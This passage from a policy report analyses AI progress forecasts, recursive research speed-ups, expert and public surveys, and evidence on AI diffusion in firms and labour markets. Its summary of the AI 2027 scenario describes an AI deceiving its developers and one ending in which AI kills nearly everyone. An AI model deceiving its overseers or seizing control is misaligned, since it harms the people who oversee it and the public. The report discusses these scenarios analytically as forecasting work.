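3. How much more capable AI becomes when software improves. They estimate 6.5, using a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

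The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the unknown quantity must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a one-point rise on the index, such as the rise from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would have to increase Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual increase. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the Claude model of February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI saved engineers time. By this spring, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They think the staff were probably exaggerating, so they conclude the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

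However, their figure is an average over more than a year, so it doesn't show how much the latest models add. In October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A doubling would pass the 15% test if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5.

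That is reason to measure the effect properly, but not yet to think that the loop has become self-sustaining. The figures come from informal polls on Slack, and METR called them very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. A firm doesn't become 12 times as fast just because each employee does, since experiments still take time and chips. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish to settle the question, including how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents.

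### What a feedback loop would do to *T*

If Mythos's 80% time horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a working year in April 2029. In the accelerating case, where each doubling is 7% shorter than the last, it would get there in July 2028. In the slowing case, where each doubling is 11% longer, it would get there in March 2031. These rough estimates assume that the horizon doubles whenever software does, and that nothing else speeds it up or slows it down.

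The dates in the two cases are nearly three years apart, about as long as the EU took to adopt the AI Act, but both are before the end of 2031. METR's finding does not justify halving the doubling time to bring them forward again, because the four-month trend already includes models that Anthropic built after its research began to speed up.

The loop would also bring some of the five kinds of transformation forward more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI is more likely to accelerate first at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and that progress in messier work could stay slow. In that case *T* would shrink most for AI research, and probably for hacking, which relies on similar skills. Large changes in employment could still be years away, because they depend more on messier work.

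## What forecasters, experts and the public expect

Tests can measure how long a task AI can finish, but no test measures how close we are to AGI, mass unemployment or a major AI accident. For these events, *T* has to come from judgement. The best-known forecasts have median dates from 2028 to 2050. A median date is the one by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The forecasters may disagree less than these dates suggest, because they were mostly forecasting different events.

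### How people make the forecasts

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

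The group used to base this date on METR's time horizons alone. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which it prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Suppose AI makes programmers *U* times as fast, so that the gain over working without it is *U* − 1. In the simple version of the model, this gain doubles every *d* months until programmers are *V* times as fast, which marks the arrival of the Automated Coder. The wait in months is

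*d* × log₂((*V* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's best guesses are a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. These put the milestone about 21 months away, in May 2028. If today's speed-up were only 1.04, his rough lower bound, the milestone would be 44 months away, still in spring 2030. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it by almost as much.

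The doubling time is the weakest input. It relies on Anthropic staff, who estimated a 1.25-fold speed-up in September 2025 and a 4-fold speed-up in April 2026. These estimates aren't strictly comparable because the first is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean from a separate survey.

All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. Its forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. That assumption is right for comparing *L* with *T*, since the question is how long governments have if they do nothing.

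The largest regular survey of AI forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month it questions AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, about 60 "superforecasters" (people who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public. AI Impacts, another research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences.

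Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts, which anyone can enter and later revise. In late July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed about 1,800 forecasters on one question and 1,900 on another. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026).

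In the table, "experts", "superforecasters" and "public" refer to the LEAP groups. Most entries in the last column are bounds derived from the published dates.

| Who | When asked | Event | Median | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | Over 50% |
| Experts | Apr–May 2026 | Same | 2030 | Over 50% |
| Public | Apr–May 2026 | Same | 2037 | Under 50% |
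| Kokotajlo | Apr 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Over 50% |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Before 2030 | 60–80% |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | 2028 | At least 60% |
| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Aug 2028 | Over 50% |
| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | First general AI system | Oct 2032 | Under 50% |
| AI Impacts | Latest round | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Under 50% |
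| Superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 | Under 40% |
| Experts | Apr–May 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | Under 20% |
| Experts | May–Jun 2026 | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2035, if before 2051 | About 16% |
| Experts | May–Jun 2026 | US, UK or EU restricts an AI release on safety grounds | 2030 | Over 50% |

The 2047 and 2050 dates for AGI are often quoted without their condition, which is that AGI arrives before 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the experts put a 25% chance on its coming by 2039 and 75% by 2065. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived moves to the late 2050s.

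### Different events or different opinions?

The same experts forecast 2030 for eight-hour software tasks and 2050 for AGI, a gap of 20 years. But the experts and superforecasters differed by only two years on the software tasks and three on AGI.

The AGI dates are late partly because LEAP's definition is demanding. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

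Of Metaculus's two questions, the one with the earlier date requires a system to play an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, among other things. The one with the later date requires it to assemble a model car, so that date depends partly on robotics. Someone could think office work will be automated by 2029 and still give a date in the 2030s.

Wording can change forecasts even when the events are nearly the same. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and the median was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap can't reflect a considered view of the technology. The researchers probably pictured something different when they read "occupation".

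Experts also disagree with one another, which the median forecasts don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The main dispute seems to be about what happens after AI can program. Kokotajlo's group expects an Automated Coder to speed up the research that leads to more general AI, while the median LEAP expert puts two decades between AI completing long programming tasks and AGI.

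#### What the 23% means

LEAP's most quoted near-term figure is 23%, for "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. The survey asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented the figure as the probability that experts gave to the scenario itself.

The share of the panel that an expert expects to call progress rapid can differ from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be ambiguous, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would an expert who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will call progress rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that many respondents had probably misread the long question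 anyway, and proposed asking for the probability directly. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

Another critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), argues that even the slowest of the three scenarios describes something close to AGI, which leaves no suitable answer for a person who expects much less. The institute has since described its slow scenario as a world where AI is merely a capable assistant. Given both problems, the 23% is a poor estimate of the chance of transformation by 2031.

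#### Transformation without AGI

LEAP also asked its experts a question that doesn't depend on the definition of AGI: how will AI's effect on society by 2040 compare with that of earlier technologies? They gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to the effect of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture, and 11% to that of the rise of humans. The total is a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's, though the same panel gives AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Most of these experts evidently think AI can change society a great deal without matching professionals at everything.

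Their economic forecasts are more moderate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports expected US growth of about 2.5% a year, rising to about 4% if AI progresses rapidly. An extra 1.5 percentage points would be a historic boom if it lasted, but far from the overnight upheaval some people mean by transformation.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known rapid scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through these steps:

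1. In early 2026, AI does much of OpenBrain's coding and speeds up its algorithmic progress by half.
2. In mid-2026, China's leaders merge the country's AI projects and put far more computing power behind them. They steal OpenBrain's best model early the next year.
3. In March 2027, OpenBrain has AI that programs better than any person, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would with people alone.
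4. By September, AI does research better than any person and the multiplier reaches 50. Staff then find signs that the system is deceiving them.
5. In one ending, OpenBrain carries on and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

The scenario assumes that AI research can speed itself up without running into a lasting shortage of chips or experiments, and that competition with China keeps both governments from stopping. If either assumption is wrong, the later steps are long delayed or never happen.

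*AI 2027* did not claim that events would follow this exact course. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Detail makes a scenario useful for planning but less likely to come true. A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has about an 11% chance of happening in full.

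#### The objection to the curve

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) criticises the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. One important version of the model behind AI 2027's dates relies on this assumption. If the first doubling takes four months, all the doublings, however many there are, fit within 40 months. Under this assumption, superhuman AI arrives soon almost regardless of how capable AI is today.

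If the target is ten doublings away, AI reaches it in 26 months on that curve. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, the target would be 20 doublings away but would take only 35 months, nine months longer. With a constant doubling time, the same change would add 40 months. Such a large change in the starting point barely changes the model's forecast, so the data have little influence on it.

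The AI Futures Project now accepts part of this. It lists disagreement about the shape of the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, because different assumptions about that shape can lead to vastly different dates. Lifland had already distrusted the old model's output, which was December 2028 for a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. He chose 2030 instead, which he now thinks was closer to right.

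#### How the authors grade it

Kokotajlo's group periodically compares the scenario with actual events. Early in 2026 it concluded that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August it raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%. At 80%, a development that takes four months in the scenario would take five in reality.

AI may not have sped up as much as the two grades suggest, because the group also dropped some of the oldest predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, and began grading companies' internal and public models separately. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

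The scenario got the spread of AI coding in early 2026 about right. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the actual gap was about seven. It did worse on politics. It had China merging its AI projects, which hasn't happened as far as the authors can tell. By their numbers, their largest error was expecting public attention to AI to rise far more than it did, though they suspect they picked a bad survey to measure it. They also doubt that real AI companies have reached the level of security that OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, had by this stage.

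This is a better record than most detailed scenarios would have, and the authors deserve credit for publishing the grades. But so far the grades mainly cover the easier part of the scenario, the period up to 2026, which mostly extends trends that were already visible. The extraordinary claims, the fiftyfold speed-up and the loss of control, concern 2027 and later, so their accuracy is still unknown.

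### Who has been right so far?

Expert panels have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI's test results would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. When it checked 38 of the tournament's questions in 2025, the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. They had overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't cautious about everything. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

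AI researchers made similar mistakes about their own field. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. In the 2023 survey they said 2025, even though AI could arguably already write such code. Between the two surveys, their estimate of when AI will be able to do every task became 13 years earlier.

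More recent panels have not fully corrected for this. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three of the problems.

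LEAP's forecasts for METR's test may be wrong in the same way. In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But they didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, which implies little more than one further doubling in over three years. These are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no single expert expected such an abrupt slowdown. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Even at the slower measured rate of one doubling every seven months, the best horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027.

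People who forecast the automation of work have tended to predict it too early, so it would be rash to conclude that all experts' dates are too late. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists ten years later. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, the share at his own company was just over 80%.

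Panels could have forecast AI's test results too late, and others predicted automation too early, for the same reason, that AI improves fastest at work that is easy to test. Radiologists, for example, do more than read scans, and hospitals would have to trust, buy and integrate any system that replaced them. The record is therefore a reason to move forecasts of test results earlier, but much less of a reason to move forecasts about jobs. The evidence for the two errors is also uneven, because the panels answered fixed lists of questions, while the failed automation predictions are famous because they failed.

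Some forecasts for advanced AI have moved later even though AI has improved a great deal. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system was 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 by July 2026. Kokotajlo's forecast also moved later after he began writing *AI 2027*, then became somewhat earlier again. A forecaster can reasonably choose a later date while AI improves, if it improves less than expected. But short-term swings of a year or two are so common that there is little reason to read much into the latest one.

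### Forecasts by company heads

The heads of AI companies tend to give earlier dates than the panels. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. One obvious explanation is that investors will pay more for a company they think is about to build AGI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s remark that some of the grandest claims may be made "with at least one eye on marketing".

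Marketing doesn't explain everything they say. Warning that a product may destroy jobs or kill people invites regulation, and several of these companies have paused training or held back a model at some cost. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, still gives early dates, though his group's reputation now depends partly on a scenario in which AI advances rapidly.

Selection may matter as much as incentives. Someone who thinks AGI is 40 years away is unlikely to found a company to build it, so company heads would expect AGI unusually soon even if they were all sincere. Journalists then quote their most striking statements. Selection also affects Metaculus, whose users choose which questions to answer. It affects the expert surveys to a lesser degree, because people with strong views may be more willing to reply.

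Company heads know things that other forecasters don't, because they have seen models that nobody outside their companies has tested. This helps them most in predicting the next year or so and what their own systems can do, but helps little in predicting how quickly hospitals or law firms will change. Clark's forecast is more useful than most because it includes a date and a probability. He gave a 60% chance that an AI will have built its own successor by the end of 2028. If none has, that will count against him, but it won't show that his forecast was unreasonable.

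### Do experts think governments will keep up?

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked specialists in European AI policy about the pacing problem. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them. In an ordinary Delphi, by contrast, participants see one another's answers so that they can move towards a consensus.

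The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Only 12 answered both, so there were 29 respondents in total, most of them academics, think-tank staff or EU policymakers. Most of the second-round questions were new, so the results are more like those of two small surveys than of one group refining its judgement.

In the first round, 18 of the 22 respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. The other four were neutral. Most found this outcome undesirable. While 86% wanted strong global institutions for governing AI, 28% thought they were likely by the end of the decade. Ojanen and colleagues call this difference a "desirability-probability gap".

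One participant called the idea that regulation lags behind innovation an old argument that is not universally true. In this person's view, rules express what a society values, and technologies have to fit the rules. Another thought democracies are slow because they have to consult every group in society.

In the second round, participants rated measures for keeping the AI Act up to date. They ranked enough money and staff for enforcement first, with 84% calling it important, ahead of the power to update the Act's details. They ranked technology-neutral wording lower and regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision, last. Late standards and missing authorities have since held up the Act's high-risk rules, which fits this ranking.

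The 18 out of 22 result is weaker evidence than it may appear. The panel had almost nobody from industry. The question also combined two claims, that AI would be too fast and that gaps would result, and almost any gap would satisfy the second. It didn't cover how late governments would be or what harm that would do. The ten-year period ran from 2024 to 2034, so someone could agree with the statement and still reject the five-year claim.

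In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Some who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new powers over general-purpose models. Those who expected a late one thought companies' own restraint would replace state action.

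Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released, but it shows that a government can restrict a model without a new AI law.

These experts think a first restriction will probably come before a major accident. They gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an accident, if it happens, comes by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The median expert is more hopeful about governments than the Delphi panel was for this pair of events. But restricting one release may not affect the system that eventually causes the accident. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk partly because it leaves society less time to adapt.

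### What the public thinks

In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Other polls found similar totals. In a Fox News poll in January, 59% said AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and YouGov (2026) found 65% around the start of June. The results differ more by party and age. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, while YouGov found 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans did. AP-NORC also found more concern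 among people under 30 than among those over 60, but in the Fox poll older voters were more likely to say "too fast". Claims about a partisan or generational divide over AI's speed therefore need caution.

These answers express a preference and shouldn't count as forecasts. The public members of LEAP expect slower progress than the experts. They expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2037, while the experts said 2030, and they expected AI to have a smaller effect by 2040. People can, without contradiction, want AI to slow down and also expect less from it than specialists do.

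The preference for slower AI development predates the latest models. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down in July 2023, while 8% wanted to speed it up. A think tank that favours caution commissioned the poll, which asked a different question from this year's, so comparing its 72% with this year's 64% can't show a decline. But a large majority already wanted slower development when AI was far less capable, so today's majority is weak evidence that AI has recently started to develop faster than society can adapt.

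Public opinion could matter more for the regulatory lag, because elected politicians respond to it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties' supporters, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. By May, 77% of voters called federal action extremely or very urgent, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). Congress hadn't passed a general law on frontier models by early December, so majority support in polls is clearly not enough. People can call for regulation in a poll without giving anything up or choosing between the rival bills.

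Voters also doubt that the government would regulate well. In the January poll, 63% lacked confidence in its ability to do so, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. In September, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. Confidence varies widely between countries, from 45% in the UK and 49% in the US to 70% in India and 86% in China, in a KPMG study that Axios cited in 2023. People in China may be less candid about their government, but the British and American figures suggest that many voters who want AI regulated expect their own governments to do it badly.

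## What the use of AI in firms and the labour market shows

Even if AGI came within a few years, firms and public services might take much longer to change. The best-known argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will probably spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, not that it is trivial. They argue that anyone who thinks otherwise needs specific evidence.

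### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages:

1. Invention. Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation. Companies use those methods to build products.
3. Adoption. A person, team or firm decides to use a product.
4. Diffusion. Use spreads through society, which may require firms, social norms and laws to change.

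A better model speeds up the first stage but leaves most of the obstacles in the later stages. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and retraining, but this took over two decades because developers could expand each round only as far as safety allowed. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in testing but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its good test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

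Electrification is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant new ways of hiring, training and managing workers. Steam was also slow to raise productivity. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy.

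At electricity's pace of forty years, AI would transform output and employment by 2062, counting from ChatGPT's release. To do so by the end of 2031, it would have to spread more than four times as fast. That isn't impossible, since people can use a chatbot without first wiring a building. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that instant access has removed one delay, but think it has made adoption only slightly faster.

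In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they write that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. A rapid change in how firms work would therefore be evidence against their argument, but a longer time horizon is not.

### What this would mean for governments

If they are right, *T* is long for the kinds of transformation that show up in national statistics, and governments can respond to the effects of AI as people use it, without predicting its future capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan think most benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives policymakers many places to intervene.

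Law also slows diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Safety concerns are a major reason, and regulators often enforce safety requirements. For example, a company can't sell a diagnostic system as a medical device until a regulator allows it. In such fields the timing of deployment depends on the government, so *L* and *T* are not independent.

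Compared with most writers on the pacing problem, Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried that a law will lock in categories too early. For instance, a rule that treats all AI in hiring as high-risk covers software that only reads scanned forms as well as software that rejects applicants.

Slow diffusion doesn't justify postponing every law. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument doesn't extend to harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Governments may also get little warning even when diffusion is slow. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that AI companions and the damage done by chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers.

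### How many firms use AI

The main American source is a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Older figures from the survey are much lower, but the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The question used to cover only the use of AI to produce goods or services, and now covers its use in any business function. Comparing answers from before and after the change would therefore exaggerate the growth.

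The measured rate of AI use also depends on whether a survey counts firms or people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers, because large firms use it more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. Many of them presumably work for firms that would say they don't use AI, or use chatbots without telling their employer.

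The share of firms using AI rose by four percentage points in eight months, or half a point a month. At that pace, about 54% of firms would use AI by the end of 2031. If adoption follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, the figure would be about 68%. Firms' short-term plans also suggest steady growth. TechInformed reports that in late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

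None of these surveys measures how much work AI does. A firm counts as a user even if only one department uses a chatbot to draft emails. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%. Use has grown since then, so the figures are better evidence of the gap between having a tool and relying on it than of AI's effect today.

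### From more code to more software

AI is most capable at programming, so any rapid change should be visible there first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The officer measured output in merged pull requests, which are accepted changes to a program that colleagues normally check first. The company put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI.

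It reached the target in the tenth month. He and his colleagues had records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for trends affecting everyone by comparing them with co-workers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising with experience. With the strictest adjustment for the time of year and other company-wide changes, output reached 1.5 times its earlier level. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

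Ten months is slow compared with the four months in which AI's time horizon doubles, but very fast compared with electrification. It is unclear how far other firms could match it. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound because conditions at the company were so favourable. Most of the gain was in newer code, with very little in the old code that many large organisations still depend on.

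Each reviewer also had to handle about twice as many changes, automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved code without comment. The rate at which engineers later had to undo changes stayed flat, so quality hadn't visibly suffered. But the number of merged changes can double without customers getting twice as much software.

#### Why the gains shrink

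*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines that difference using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Successive generations of tools, up to autonomous agents, raised the number of saved code changes by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

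They attribute this to human bottlenecks, since someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither can replace the other, while an elasticity of one, which Thomas Kwa assumed in his estimate for Anthropic, would mean that they can replace each other fairly well.

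A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *a* be AI's contribution and *h* human effort, both set to 1 at the start and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½ × *a*^(−3) + ½ × *h*^(−3))^(−1/3)

If *a* rises by 180% to 2.8 and people work no harder, output rises by 24%, and no further increase in *a* could bring the total gain above 26%. With an elasticity of one, the same 180% would have raised output by 67%. So if the elasticity is 0.25 and stays there, much better coding agents would add almost no further output until AI also took over the steps that people now do.

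That second condition is the weak point, because the elasticity describes today's division of labour. An agent that could test and release software on its own would remove some of the bottlenecks. Delay may also explain part of the gap, since software begun this spring may not be ready for release. And total use of apps is a poor measure of their value, because people have limited time and a better app may replace a worse one.

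An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), found a smaller effect. It used a program trained to recognise AI-written code and estimated that, in the US, AI wrote 29% of new functions in the programming language Python, but that this had raised developers' output by only 3.6%. The estimate appeared in January, so it doesn't reflect the models of 2026.

### Profits, jobs and output

Companies also report much use of AI but less effect on their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of surveyed firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, and the effect could be growing at the firms that report one even though their share is flat. Competition could also force firms to pass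 the gains to customers as lower prices, so AI could be changing the economy without raising profits.

The clearest warning about jobs concerns young people. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen track employment with records from a large payroll company. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A plausible reason is that AI does the routine work firms used to give to beginners.

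The 19% figure is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers in those jobs who were laid off. Part of such a gap can come from growth in other occupations, or from firms hiring fewer beginners while keeping existing staff. Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Software firms, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose. Payroll records can show when and where hiring fell, but they can't rule out causes other than AI, because nobody assigned AI to firms at random.

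Beginners are a small part of the workforce, so a fall in their hiring would take time to show in national totals. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson discussed whether AI is a normal technology in his article *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, summarises the economic picture on which they and Thompson agree. GDP growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Anthropic's head of economics had also found no material rise in unemployment.

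This counts against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but it is weaker evidence about 2031. National figures would look much the same at this stage whether AI took five years to spread or forty. They also combine the effects of AI with everything else that affects growth, including data centre construction, which raises output before anyone uses the computers productively.

### Signs of faster change

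AI companies' revenue is growing far faster than the other economic measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September 2026. Reuters, also citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

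Together, that revenue is about $135 billion a year, or less than half a percent of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. But if it tripled every year, it would exceed $3.6 trillion by late 2029, more than a tenth of today's US GDP. Few things in the economy have ever grown that fast at that size. Some of the spending is also investors' money, because start-ups use AI heavily. Even so, businesses would not keep paying so much more each year for tools that did little for them. If revenue is still tripling each year in 2028, the argument that AI will take decades to spread through the economy will look weak.

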